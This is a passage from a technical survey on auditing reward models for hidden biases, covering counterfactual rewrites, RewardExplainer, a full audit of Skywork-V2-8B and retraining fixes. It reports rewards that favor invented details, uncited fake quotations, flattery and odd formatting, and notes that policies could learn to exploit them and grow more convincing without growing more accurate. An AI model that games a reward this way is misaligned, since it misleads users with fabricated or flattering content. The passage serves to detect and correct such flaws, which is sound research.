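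They applied this to three small reward models, only one of which had trained on a dataset about harmful requests. On that dataset, that model's preferences depended most on attributes such as harmlessness and sensitivity, which suggests that the method detects real differences between models. The method also revealed some odd preferences. When a response declined to help someone bet on dog fights, making it disrespectful or adding incorrect information raised its reward.

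A flip rate depends on both the effect of the edit and how close the original scores were. An edit that lowers the reward by 1 point reverses a preference based on a 0.5-point lead but not one based on a 3-point lead. Jiang and colleagues found a reversing edit for each of the two responses in 80% of pairs from a dataset of helpful conversations, but in only 33% of pairs from HelpSteer2. They kept only HelpSteer2 pairs in which one response was better on every rating, so the leads were probably larger, although the responses were also much longer. Semifactuals, the edits that don't reverse the preference, also combine edits that moved the reward too little with edits that moved it the wrong way. The average change in reward avoids both problems.

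### RewardExplainer

RewardExplainer, which He and colleagues introduced in September 2026, lets a language model propose its own explanations and trains it on the results of the edits. The model reads a prompt with a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring response and proposes behaviors that may explain the difference in score.

Before any editing, another language model judges whether each response shows the proposed behavior and copies out up to five short phrases as evidence. The proposal goes forward only if the behavior is clearly present in the higher-scoring response and absent or much weaker in the other. The rewriter then adds the behavior to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, using the phrases to locate the edits. Its instructions forbid correcting mistakes or adding facts, and it can decline if no small edit would work. The proposal passes if adding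 the behavior raises the reward and removing it lowers the reward, by any amount.

The evidence phrases helped most with removals. On a 10-point scale for rewrite quality, removals averaged 9.3 with the full procedure and 8.0 when the rewriter received only the description. Additions averaged 9.6 and 9.4. GPT-5-mini both wrote and graded these edits, but GPT-4.1-mini's grades showed a similar pattern.

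Even highly rated edits can change more than the target behavior. In one example, the prompt was "Why can cattle fly?" and the proposed behavior was answering directly before giving context. The lower-scoring response was muddled about whether cattle have wings. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start raised its reward from 0.30 to 3.03, but also made the response more accurate. Moving the correct conclusion from the start of the higher-scoring response to the end was a cleaner test, and it lowered the reward from 7.06 to 5.75.

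He and colleagues first trained small language models to imitate explanations written by GPT-4o. For each of 4,000 new pairs, they sampled four sets of proposals, removed duplicates and tested the rest with edits. They then used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on preferred and rejected outputs, with the proposals that passed as the preferred outputs and an equal number that failed as the rejected ones. The training took a few hours on a single graphics processor for the smaller models.

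They tested the result on 300 unseen pairs, with three proposals for each. These are the success rates for the reward model FsfairX:

| Source of explanations | Adding raised the reward | Removing lowered the reward | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of 15 attributes | 27.4% | 28.3% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% |
| Best trained explainer, before learning from the edits | 45.0% | 42.5% | 32.3% |
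| Best trained explainer, after learning from the edits | 65.3% | 58.6% | 48.4% |

The best trained explainer has only 4 billion parameters. Before learning from the edits, it did slightly worse than GPT-4o, its teacher, so its current lead over GPT-4o comes from that feedback. On the other two reward models, the best rates for both edits were 41.4% and 45.3%.

### Whether a failed edit refutes an explanation

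Even the best explainer's proposals failed more often than not, although nearly all of them fit the responses. A judge model that saw only a proposal and the two responses identified the higher-scoring response 91.6% of the time.

The failures probably include proposals that nobody could test. The best explainer's three success rates correspond to 588, 527 and 436 out of 900, the total number of proposals, so a proposal apparently counted as a failure if the evidence check rejected it or the rewriter declined. This would also help explain why GPT-4o's proposals succeeded less than half the time in each direction, when random changes in reward would go the right way half the time.

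A single pair is also too noisy to refute an explanation. A reward model can score two wordings of the same content differently. *reWordBench* (2025) adds a penalty during training to reduce this sensitivity. Suppose the incidental changes in each edit shift the reward by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, independently in the two directions:

| True effect of the attribute | One edit moves the reward the right way | Both edits do |
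|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 36% |
| 0.4 | 84% | 71% |
| 0.8 | 98% | 95% |

An attribute with a true effect of 0.1 would fail 64% of the time, and one with no effect would fail 75% of the time, so a failure is weak evidence for telling them apart. With the same noise, averaging the results of one edit on each of about 126 prompts would give an 80% chance of detecting the 0.1-point effect at the 0.05 level. Failure on a single pair is better evidence against a large effect, provided the edit worked as intended.

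Passing on a single pair is weak evidence too, because a quarter of useless proposals would pass by luck under these assumptions, and a change of any size counts. In one published example, the rewards for two responses to a question about waves differed by 8.8 points. The proposed explanation was that the better response invited the user to specify the type of wave. This explanation passed in both directions, but removing the invitation lowered the reward by only 0.3 points, less than 4% of the difference.

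The choice of responses may also make the test too easy to pass. In a study of AI reviewers, Li and colleagues found that low initial scores tended to rise after rewriting and high ones to fall. Something similar could happen with a reward model, because an unusually high score may be partly due to lucky wording that almost any edit could disturb. RewardExplainer adds behaviors to low-scoring responses and removes them from high-scoring ones, so this tendency would help every proposal pass, whether the behavior is added or removed. Researchers could measure the size of this effect by making placebo edits to the same responses.

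Noisy tests can still train a better proposer, since real effects pass more often than imaginary ones and training averages over thousands of results. But the proposer may also learn to suggest behaviors whose edits improve the response in other ways, as in the cattle example. He and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini as the rewriter in training and GPT-5-mini in testing, which only partly protects against this because both models come from OpenAI.

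An investigator should therefore treat an explanation of a single pair as a hypothesis and test it on many prompts. The test can still be too small, as with the 27 usable edits for the strongest pattern in *UNMASK*, so the investigator should report the average effect with an interval.

### A checklist for accepting a rewrite

More prompts reduce random noise, but they can't correct an error that most of the rewrites share. *VoirDire* (2026), which uses rewrites to correct language-model judges, shows mathematically that checks don't have to catch every error if the unintended changes stay small relative to the intended one. Small effects therefore need stricter checks. An unintended gain of 0.05 points hardly matters when the attribute's true effect is 1 point, but it makes a true effect of 0.1 points look 50% larger.

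*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) describes a practical routine for rewriting responses. The editor must leave even awkward phrasing alone and can declare an edit infeasible. Claude Sonnet judges each rewrite, Claude Opus tries once to correct any that fail, and the researchers discard those that fail again. Investigators who use this routine should record how many rewrites fail in each direction, because the rewrites that pass may come from responses that were unusually easy to edit.

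For a reward model audit, a rewrite should meet these conditions:

- A validator that doesn't know which version is which finds the attribute in one and not in the other.
- A word-by-word comparison shows no changes beyond those the attribute requires, and any difference in length comes from the attribute itself.
- Both versions make the same factual claims, including the same mistakes, unless the attribute concerns the facts.
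- The edited response is coherent, still answers the prompt, and resembles something the policy could plausibly write.
- If the investigator uses RATE, the version with the attribute and the version without it have both been through the rewriter and are equally polished.
- The investigator accepts or rejects the rewrite before seeing its reward.

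## A complete audit of one reward model

Wang and colleagues carried out nearly the whole procedure on Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open-weight reward model, and published the figures behind each result. Their paper came out in February 2026, and they report the same findings in their abstract in the program of ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference.

The audit left out only the reward gap between natural responses with and without an attribute, for the reason given earlier. As soon as the proposer suggests an attribute, a rewriter adds it to existing responses, and the resulting change in reward determines whether the attribute stays in the search.

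### Two numbers for each attribute

The audit measures each attribute's effect on the reward and its win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version with the attribute. As before, an attribute counts as a bias only if its effect is above zero and its win rate is below one half.

On prompts from people who believe a conspiracy theory, for example, one attribute was a suggestion to see a mental health professional if the topic is causing distress. Adding it raised the reward by about 2.8 points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that corresponds to a 94% chance that a person would prefer the version with the suggestion, but the judge preferred it only 21% of the time.

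### Searching for candidates

Wang and colleagues ran a separate search on each of the 20 handwritten topics, which include Python debugging, workplace emails, dream interpretation, the assistant's own consciousness, and questions about events that never happened. Five of the six models that wrote the responses have 9 billion parameters or fewer, which affects the results, as discussed below.

Wang and colleagues show the proposer several responses to one prompt, sorted by reward, with the scores inverted. They subtract each reward from the highest in its group, so rewards of 2.4, 2.1, 0.6 and 0.1 become 0, 0.3, 1.8 and 2.3. They then ask which features are more common in the low-scoring responses. This makes the task look like finding faults, but the low-scoring responses are the ones with the highest rewards, so the features the proposer names are ones the reward model may favor. Findeis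 and colleagues similarly told a proposer that someone had been choosing bad responses on purpose.

The first proposals, reduced to 64 by merging similar ones, then go through five rounds of selection:

| Round | Attributes tested, before merging duplicates | Prompts used | Attributes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 to 4 | 80 (16 survivors and 64 new variations) | 32 | 16 |
| 5 | 80 (16 survivors and 64 new variations) | 32 | 10 |

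From the second round on, a language model writes four variations of each surviving attribute. Its input includes the attribute's scores so far and the other attributes in the population. The search therefore covers 64 + 4 × 64 = 320 attributes per topic. Every round retests the survivors on a new sample of prompts, so an attribute that did well by luck has several chances to fail.

Each round first measures each attribute's effect on the reward and removes up to 40% of the attributes, but none that raise the reward. Only the rest go to the judge, whose calls were the main expense of the audit. A second filter then removes up to 30%, but none with a win rate below one half.

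The last step of a round has to balance two goals, a large effect and a low win rate with the judge, because an attribute can do well on one and poorly on the other. The search keeps attributes on the Pareto frontier, meaning those that no other attribute beats on both measures. For example, three of the audit's eventual findings were the mental health suggestion, with an effect of 2.8 and a win rate of 21%; triple spaces between words, with 1.2 and 2%; and a claim to learn continuously, with 0.8 and 12%. If these had competed on one topic, the first two would be on the frontier. The third would not, because triple spaces have a larger effect and a lower win rate. If the frontier has too few attributes, the search sets those aside, adds the next frontier from the attributes that remain, and repeats this until it has enough.

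Twenty searches that each keep ten attributes can yield at most 200. Wang and colleagues filtered the results on a second set of prompts, which left 17 attributes from seven topics, and then used the third set of prompts.

### Requiring two rewriters out of three

For the final test, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast each edited the same responses to add each attribute. Any one model might tend to make other changes that raise the reward, so Wang and colleagues require evidence from at least two models.

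Counting how many of the three p-values fall below the threshold would not be valid, as Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, explain for the similar problem of comparing two algorithms on many datasets. The audit instead uses a partial conjunction test, which asks whether at least $r$ of $n$ effects are real. Djordjilović, Sofer and Dreyfuss (2025), in *Directional replicability*, give the Bonferroni form:

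$$p_{r/n} = (n - r + 1)\,p_{(r)},$$

where $p_{(r)}$ is the $r$-th smallest p-value. With two out of three, this is twice the second-smallest. The smallest can't count as evidence for a second real effect, because a single faulty rewriter could make it as small as you like. That leaves two p-values, and an ordinary Bonferroni correction for two tests doubles the smaller one. Dror and colleagues point out that this form holds however the tests depend on each other, which matters here because all three rewriters edit the same responses.

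Consider one of the weaker candidates, a statement that staying vigilant shows responsible skepticism, added to answers about conspiracy theories. Each rewriter edited about 254 responses. The p-values below are recalculated from the published effects and intervals, as one-sided tests:

| Rewriter | Effect, with 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.24 ± 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.05 ± 0.25 | below 0.000001 |
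| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.39 ± 0.21 | 0.00015 |

The second-smallest p-value is 0.00015. Doubling it gives 0.0003, and multiplying that by 17, the number of candidates, gives about 0.005. The paper reports 0.0043, and the difference comes from rounding in the published intervals. Both values are below the 0.01 threshold, so the effect on the reward passes.

The paper is inconsistent about this last multiplication. Its text describes a correction within each topic, which would mean multiplying by 3 here, but the caption of its results table gives 17. The published p-values fit a factor of 17, and the same attributes pass with either factor.

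### Ten attributes that passed

An attribute had to pass this test for both its effect on the reward and the judge's win rate, and ten of the 17 did. The figures are in the order GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast.

| Topic | Attribute | Effect on reward | Judge win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up events | Quotes a named official or agency without a citation | 1.29, 1.24, 1.10 | 18%, 14%, 8% |
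| AI consciousness | Explains technical or abstract terms in parentheses | 2.16, 1.47, 1.54 | 36%, 39%, 26% |
| AI consciousness | Claims to learn continuously | 0.84, 0.95, 0.57 | 12%, 11%, 12% |
| Political opinions | Opens by promising objective, unbiased analysis "as an AI" | 1.16, 1.33, 1.32 | 36%, 41%, 40% |
| Political opinions | Puts triple spaces between words | 1.27, 1.20, 1.00 | 2%, 2%, 2% |
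| Conspiracy theories | Calls vigilance responsible skepticism | 0.24, 1.05, 0.39 | 22%, 36%, 9% |
| Conspiracy theories | Suggests a mental health professional if the topic is distressing | 2.80, 3.20, 2.46 | 21%, 26%, 17% |
| Conspiracy theories | Encourages gathering evidence | 1.73, 2.08, −0.17 | 32%, 55%, 11% |
| Unethical requests | Adds a checklist for reporting the behavior | 2.07, 1.77, 0.58 | 12%, 33%, 16% |
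| Unethical requests | Describes mistakes that lead to getting caught | 1.87, 1.57, 0.12 | 23%, 57%, 21% |

The evidence for two of these attributes is weaker than for the other eight. For "encourages gathering evidence", the effect on the reward comes from the edits by GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, but the judge's dislike comes from those by GPT-5-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast. Only GPT-5-mini's edits clearly meet both conditions. The same is true of "describes mistakes that lead to getting caught". Both attributes passed because the rule tests the two conditions separately. If edits by the same two rewriters had to meet both conditions, eight attributes would remain.

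The seven failures had different causes. Adding "Hope this helps!" raised the reward by about 0.9 points with every rewriter, but the judge had no preference either way. Adding a sentence about what would change the assistant's view raised the reward by 1.7 to 3.1 points, but the judge's verdict depended on which rewriter wrote it. In other cases the effect came mostly from one rewriter. When GPT-5-mini replaced short lines with long bullet points in answers about TikTok videos, the reward rose by 6.4 points, the largest figure in the audit. When Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same change, the reward rose by 0.3. If GPT-5-mini had been the only rewriter, this would probably have been the audit's most dramatic finding.

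### Triple spaces

Triple spaces are the oddest result, and the search found them through variations on a proposal about a typo. None of the sampled responses had triple spaces, so a proposer that only compared high-reward with low-reward responses could not have found them. The step that writes variations can propose attributes missing from the samples, because the rewriter can add them to a response even if no model has ever produced them.

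Wang and colleagues then tried triple spaces on all 20 topics. They raised the reward on 11, lowered it on seven and made no clear difference on two:

| Topic | Effect of triple spaces on the reward |
|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 2.37 ± 0.24 |
| AI consciousness | 2.31 ± 0.22 |
| Political opinions | 1.39 ± 0.31 |
| Medical advice | 1.09 ± 0.31 |
| How-to guides | 0.25 ± 0.31 |
| High school math | −1.42 ± 0.24 |
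| Python debugging | −2.20 ± 0.25 |
| Scientific explanations | −2.34 ± 0.37 |
| Workplace emails | −3.68 ± 0.43 |

The average over all 20 topics is only 0.07 points. An investigator who pooled the topics would have concluded that spacing doesn't affect Skywork-V2-8B's scores, when it raises them a lot on some topics and lowers them a lot on others. The paper's summary, that the model "often" favors redundant spacing, is fair but leaves out the topics where the model does the opposite.

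It's not obvious why the sign changes. The topics with large penalties mostly call for something specific, such as working code or an email someone could send. On the topics with large gains, small models tend to give disclaimers like "I don't have personal opinions". Those disclaimers may start with such low rewards that almost any change would raise them. Splitting the results by starting reward would test this.

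### Invented details

Two of the 17 candidates came from questions about events that never happened. One was the uncited quotation. In a typical pair, the original response said it couldn't verify whether an update to the game Elden Ring had enabled play between consoles and PCs, and the edited version added that the game's developer had stated "No crossplay changes." The other candidate, a false claim to have run a search, failed the final test because the effect was large with only one rewriter.

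Both looked like examples of a broader pattern. Before seeing the test-set results, Wang and colleagues wrote their own attribute for invented details and subtly false information about the event. They told the rewriters to preserve the response's tone, its approximate length, and whether it refused or complied. The invented details raised the reward by 2.52 ± 0.51 points, about twice as much as the quotation. The judge preferred the version with invented details 15.6% of the time.

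This is the most worrying result in the audit, since a policy could easily learn to invent details but would rarely happen to write triple spaces. Wang and colleagues speculate that rewards like this are one reason language models become more convincing during training without becoming more accurate. The result also shows that the search can find a real preference but describe it too narrowly. A developer who fixed only the reward for fake quotations would have left most of this preference in place.

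### Lists and other formatting

The formatting test described earlier used the same kind of rewriting. In that test, Skywork-V2-8B favored lists in how-to guides but not across a broad set of prompts. Wang and colleagues instructed the rewriters to keep the facts and all other formatting the same, since a model that adds a list may well add headings and bold text too. Earlier researchers had reported that reward models favor lists, so the test recovers a known preference and narrows it to how-to guides, where a list is often the right format.

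### Whether repeated rounds helped

Wang and colleagues tested whether repeated selection and variation helps by comparing three searches that each used 320 candidates in total. The first was the five-round search. The second used three rounds with eight variations of each survivor, and the third generated all 320 candidates at the start and tested them once.

Adding up the effects of the surviving attributes would favor a search that found the same bias ten times. The comparison therefore uses a score that discounts repetition. It drops attributes whose judge win rate is above some limit, sorts the rest from the largest effect to the smallest, and computes

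$$\text{score} = \sum_i \text{effect}(A_i)\,\Big(1 - \max_{j<i}\, \text{similarity}(A_i, A_j)\Big),$$

where the similarity comes from embeddings of the descriptions. Suppose three attributes have effects of 3, 2 and 1 points. The second is nearly a copy of the first, with a similarity of 0.9, and the third has a similarity of at most 0.2 to either. The score is 3 + 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.8 = 4, compared with a plain total of 6.

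The five-round search did best, followed by three rounds and then one. But Wang and colleagues ran each search only once, and they say a rigorous conclusion would need more runs. Only six topics produced any survivors. Political opinions, the topic where the main audit found triple spaces, was not one of them, even though the five-round search used the main audit's settings. An audit's findings apparently vary a good deal from run to run.

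The comparison also doesn't show that the variations caused the improvement. The longer searches retested their surviving attributes on new prompts, which would leave fewer that had scored well by chance to fail in the final filtering. Wang and colleagues write in the ICML abstract that iteration "outperforms" a single round, but in a version of the paper listed at ICLR 2026 they claim only that it "provides benefits", which fits the evidence better.

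### Planted biases

To estimate how many biases the first step misses, Wang and colleagues planted three of their own: opening with a word like "Sure" or "Certainly", using section headers, and using lists. A short program can detect each of these exactly. They used the same model as both the reward model and the judge, adding a fixed bonus for the planted attribute to the reward model's score and subtracting the same amount from the judge's. They also added random noise to both scores to represent everything else that affects a reward. They then checked whether the proposer named the planted attribute.

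The proposer did best when many responses had the attribute and many lacked it, and much worse when nearly all or nearly none had it. We would expect this from a method that depends on contrast, and it's a good reason to have a later step that can invent attributes.

The amount of noise mattered surprisingly little. The proposer still named affirmative openings when the planted bonus was so small compared with the noise that the scores contained almost no information about it. Wang and colleagues infer that the proposer doesn't strictly propose attributes that separate high-scoring from low-scoring responses. It presumably suggested affirmative openings because language models are known to use them. Findeis and colleagues exposed the same habit of relying on prior knowledge by reversing the preferences in their data.

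Recited proposals don't harm the final list, since every attribute still has to pass the tests, but they do weaken the recall test. All three planted attributes are familiar chatbot habits, which a proposer might guess without looking at any scores. This weakens the support for Wang and colleagues' reading of the results as a sign that the audit probably missed no obvious and pervasive bias. Each point in the results also rests on only ten trials, so even ten successes would be compatible with a true success rate of 72%. A harder and more useful test would plant something nobody would guess, such as a mention of goblins. It would also cover the later rounds, because this one stopped at the first proposals.

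### How much the edits can be trusted

All ten findings depend on the rewriters having added the intended attribute and changed little else. The claim that they added the attribute is well supported. For 16 of the 17 candidates, GPT-5-mini found it in at least 92% of the edited responses. For the remaining candidate, long bullet points for TikTok, it found the attribute in 77%.

The versions without the attribute are a bigger problem. To save money, Wang and colleagues used the original responses instead of making new versions, reasoning that the originals rarely had the attribute. That was true of most candidates, but 33% of the original responses on conspiracy theories already praised vigilance. If editing those responses had no effect, the measured effect is only about two thirds of the real one.

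That error makes the audit more cautious. Using the originals can also inflate an effect, because without a second rewrite nothing cancels the rewriter's polish. Wang and colleagues told the rewriters not to fix mistakes or make any other improvements, and they checked the results in three ways:

- GPT-5-mini graded the edits for unnecessary changes. Between 95% and 99% of each rewriter's edits scored 9 or 10 out of 10, though GPT-5-mini was also one of the three rewriters.
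- A language model looked at pairs of original and edited responses and guessed which attribute had been added. Another model rated 93% of the guesses as essentially or exactly right.
- For each pair of rewriters, the changes in reward on the same response had a correlation of 0.51 to 0.53.

The first two suggest that the edits made no large side changes, though both could miss a small improvement in fluency. The third is weaker evidence than it looks, because each change in reward is measured from the same original. If the original happened to score unusually low, all three edits will seem to raise the reward. Even if the edits had no effect on the reward, and each version's score contained an independent random error of the same size, the changes from two rewriters would have a correlation of 0.5.

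The effects themselves are better evidence against a general bonus for being rewritten. On conspiracy theories, the reward rose by 2.46 points when Grok 4.1 Fast added the mental health suggestion and fell by 0.17 when it added encouragement to gather evidence. If every edit had also brought polish that the reward model favored, both edits would have raised the reward. The triple-space result is even less likely to come from polish, because adding spaces requires no rewording, and a short program could repeat the test without any rewriter.

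### Additions to bare refusals

The original responses may also have been too easy to improve. Wang and colleagues print 15 randomly chosen pairs, three for each of five attributes, and in eight of them the original is little more than a refusal or a statement that the model can't verify something. In one pair, the user asks the model to confirm that contrails are a cover story for a secret spraying program, and the full original response is "I can't help with that." The edited version also recommends a mental health professional if this is causing distress, which brings it to 18 words instead of 5, despite the instruction to keep the length about the same.

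A reward model could reasonably score the longer reply higher because a bare refusal is such a poor answer to that question, rather than because it rewards referrals to therapists. A policy that explained what contrails are might not score any higher by also suggesting a therapist. The small models that wrote the responses probably refuse more often, and more curtly, than any model a developer would now train, so the measured effects may not apply to newer models.

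The same near-zero results limit this explanation too. When Grok 4.1 Fast edited answers to the unethical requests to include common mistakes that lead to getting caught, the reward rose by only 0.12 ± 0.46 points, so lengthening a refusal doesn't always raise its reward. But the checks on fidelity and agreement can't show whether the explanation is right, because a faithful edit can still raise the reward only because it follows a refusal. Two tests that don't need the expensive judge would help. One is to add a neutral sentence of the same length to the same responses, which would show how much of the gain comes from adding any text at all. The other is to report the effects separately for refusals and full answers.

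### One reward model and one judge

Wang and colleagues limited the audit to the Skywork-V2 family because of the cost of the judge. Fein and colleagues found biases in all five reward models they examined, so Skywork-V2-8B is probably not unusual in having some. It is unknown whether other reward models share these ten biases. Later, He and colleagues studied three reward models, including a smaller one from the Skywork-V2 family, but they were explaining individual scores rather than retesting this list.

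Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the judge in both the search and the final test. Over five rounds, the search selects attributes that the judge disfavors, and the test then checks whether the judge still disfavors them on new prompts. The new prompts guard against luck, but any unusual preference of the judge would affect both stages. No human raters took part, although the paper prints its example pairs so that readers can check that the edited versions are worse.

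Hardly anyone would disagree with the judge about triple spaces, which had a win rate of 2%, or about invented facts. Disagreement is more likely over short explanations in parentheses, which won up to 39% of comparisons. Some readers who ask whether an AI has feelings might be glad to have "subjective experience" explained. Having people compare 100 pairs for each of the ten attributes would take only 1,000 judgments.

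## Deciding whether a confirmed difference is a fault, and acting on it

A reward model should favor some attributes, so the investigator still has to decide whether a confirmed effect is a fault. The investigator can ask a judge model, ask people, or apply a rule the developer has written. All three would surely count a preference for triple spaces as a fault. They are more likely to disagree about attributes that suit only some prompts, such as hedging an answer or suggesting professional help.

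### Verdicts on a hedged answer

Fein and colleagues start from a written rule. If $C$ is a correct answer, $I$ is an incorrect one and $U$ stands for an added expression of doubt, the rewards should satisfy

$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I).$$

Under this rule, expressing doubt may lower the reward of a correct answer and raise that of a wrong one, but it should never push a correct answer below a wrong one. All five reward models tested broke the rule. They favored confident wrong answers, and they were less accurate by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an expression of doubt. An investigator can apply the rule only to questions with known answers.

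Human raters disagree about whether responses should sound certain. In the datasets that Movva and colleagues analyzed, HH-RLHF annotators penalized uncertainty and Reddit users favored definitive answers. But in PRISM, where people discussed contentious topics, asserting a definitive opinion lowered the win rate by 8 percentage points.

The language model GPT-5.5 helped He and colleagues decide which of RewardExplainer's findings were biases. The six biases they listed for the reward model RM-Mistral-7B include both "credibility through quantified uncertainty" and unduly assertive wording, so they treated favoring doubt and favoring confidence as faults.

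Their example shows how both can be faults. A user says that a model's expected accuracy is about 70%, varying by about 2 points between runs, and asks what to expect. The edited answer adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" that the result will be close to 70%, but nothing in the prompt supports that confidence level. Adding "give or take 2 points" would also express uncertainty, but accurately and usefully. An investigator should therefore split "expresses uncertainty" into narrower attributes, such as "states a confidence level that the prompt doesn't support", before asking anyone to judge them.

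### Verdicts on suggesting professional help

In the Skywork audit, the judge usually ruled against responses that suggested seeing a mental health professional. The suggestion applied only if the topic was causing distress, and none of the five example prompts that Wang and colleagues print for conspiracy theories mentions distress. In one, the user asks whether the moon rocks were props. The suggestion has little relevance to that question, so the judge's verdict seems reasonable.

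The investigator should not extend that verdict to a user who says that fear of surveillance keeps them awake, because a developer's written policy might require the suggestion there. The test should be run separately on prompts with and without signs of distress, with a verdict recorded for each. The judge's preferences may also differ from people's. In the earlier comparison on legal advice, GPT-5.1 disfavored answers that pointed to outside resources, while Reddit users rated them highly. That comparison used a different judge and its labels looked doubtful, but it is enough reason to ask people before training a reward model to penalize referrals.

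For some attributes, no single choice will suit everyone. Movva and colleagues found that Community Alignment annotators strongly prefer lists to paragraphs overall, but estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. They suggest letting the format vary by user, which carries less risk than personalizing political content.

### Judges that share the reward model's tastes

The audit counts an attribute as a bias only if the judge disfavors it. If the judge also favors an attribute that the reward model favors, the search discards it without reporting it.

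Bharadwaj and colleagues provide evidence that this could happen. They had four reward models, three language models acting as judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and people compare pairs of rewritten responses. The reward models and the judges both favored vague answers considerably more than people did. The judges also chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. An audit using one of these judges would probably not have flagged either preference as a fault. Newer judges may do better, but an investigator should test whether they do.

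A judge that agrees with people overall may still be wrong about a particular difference. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compares several judges and warns that overall accuracy can hide their individual preferences. For example, its Skywork judge did not share the other three judges' preference for length. A second judge with different preferences can catch some of what the first one misses.

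*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that fake references and rich formatting sway human raters as well as language models. A hurried rater might therefore approve the uncited quotations that Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected in the Skywork audit. Raters judging factual attributes need time and sources, or the investigator should apply a written rule against invented evidence.

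Ordinary ratings are cheap enough to use on every finding. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid $1 per judgment for three judgments on each of 100 pairs, which comes to about $300 per attribute before any platform fees. If people prefer the version with the attribute in 35% of cases, 100 pairs give about a 92% chance of detecting their dislike at the 0.05 level. The chance falls to about 26% if they prefer it in 45% of cases. The investigator should also send raters some attributes that both the reward model and the judge like, because the audit would otherwise miss them.

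### Whether the fault reaches the policy

A real fault may not affect training if the policy rarely or never writes text that triggers it. Wang and colleagues measured how often each attribute appeared in their sampled responses, which allows a rough ranking. As before, the optimal policy multiplies an attribute's odds by $e^{\text{effect}/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. The table uses $\beta = 1$, a stronger penalty than in the earlier examples, so that the shares don't all approach 100%.

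| Attribute | Share of sampled responses | Average effect on reward | Share at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests a mental health professional | 6.0% | 2.8 | 51% |
| Claims to learn continuously | 10.2% | 0.8 | 20% |
| Quotes an official without a citation | 1.6% | 1.2 | 5% |
| Triple spaces | None found; one in a billion assumed | 1.2 | One in 300 million |

The uncited quotation and triple spaces have about the same effect on the reward, but only the quotation is likely to become more common during training. These shares come from mostly small open models, so a developer should replace them with shares measured on the policy it is about to train.

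The developer can begin by counting how many responses show the habit. If none of 3,000 responses do, the true rate is probably below 0.1%. The developer should count separately for each topic and each set of standing instructions, because a habit can be common in one product and almost absent elsewhere.

The next step is to measure the reward gap among the policy's own responses to the same prompts, then repeat the rewrites on those responses. An effect measured on the bare refusals of small models may disappear on full answers. If it does, the fault is real but should have little effect on training this policy.

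Finally, the developer can save copies of the policy during training, have each copy answer the same prompts, and plot how often the attribute appears. Some prompts should come from outside the setting where the reward applies, which is how OpenAI discovered the goblins had spread beyond the Nerdy personality. A rising trend alone doesn't show that the reward is responsible, since unrewarded habits can spread too, as in the Diplomacy run. A short training run with the suspected preference removed from the reward would be a stronger test.

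### Retraining on targeted pairs

If the fault comes from a separate reward signal, the developer can drop that signal. OpenAI did this in the goblin case and also filtered creature words out of its training data. Such filters need checking, because most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A reward model that has learned a bad preference along with many good ones has to be corrected instead.

He et al. correct reward models with new preference pairs. They keep the response that people chose, have GPT-4o add one of the discovered biases to the rejected response, and check that the chosen response is still better. They then train the reward model on these pairs to prefer the chosen response even though the rejected one contains a feature the model favors. As a control, they train a second copy on the same amount of general preference data.

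They tested the results on RewardHackBench, which measures resistance to superficial tricks, and JudgeBench, which measures general accuracy. Each cell gives the scores before retraining, after retraining on general data, and after retraining on targeted data.

| Reward model | RewardHackBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2, 74.8, 77.8 | 58.6, 59.4, 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2, 76.2, 78.7 | 63.5, 61.6, 62.2 |
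| Skywork-V2, 1.7 billion parameters | 76.9, 77.6, 78.0 | 70.7, 71.5, 70.3 |

General data alone accounts for about 60% of FsfairX's gain and 71% of RM-Mistral-7B's. Targeting the known biases added another 3.1 and 2.5 points respectively, but only 0.4 for the Skywork model, a difference that a second training run could easily reverse. Targeted data also beat general data on a second bias test, JudgeBiasBench, by 5.3, 4.4 and 0.3 points respectively. That test comes from *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), which applies one protocol to both reward models and language-model judges. In RewardHackBench's style category, targeted data had no advantage for any of the three models, even though polished language was one of the listed biases.

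This kind of training can also overcorrect. Bharadwaj and colleagues used much the same method and compared the retrained models with human raters. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structured formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The original models had favored structure about as much as people did and flattery somewhat less, so there was no excess preference to remove.

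*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) argues that, if the goal is agreement with people, corrections should bring the reward model's preference for an attribute in line with human preferences rather than reduce it to zero. Training pairs in which the attribute always appears in the worse response push that preference toward zero or past it. Training against quantified uncertainty is particularly risky, because reward models already penalize honest doubt. The developer should add pairs in which a well-founded hedge improves the answer, then check the retrained model against the four-part rule above.

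### Correcting labels and reweighting pairs

Sometimes an audit traces a fault to particular human choices. Movva and colleagues found that LMArena users often voted for unsafe answers over correct refusals. They reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the largest values for this feature and trained a small reward model on the relabeled data. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. The "+37%" in their abstract is a gain of 37 percentage points, and the corrected model still fails more than half of the safety questions. Accuracy on the other parts stayed within the original model's margin of error.

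Reversing those labels overrules the human raters in favor of a safety standard. That seems right for toxic requests, but the feature could also pick out needless refusals of harmless requests, so someone should read the pairs before reversing their labels.

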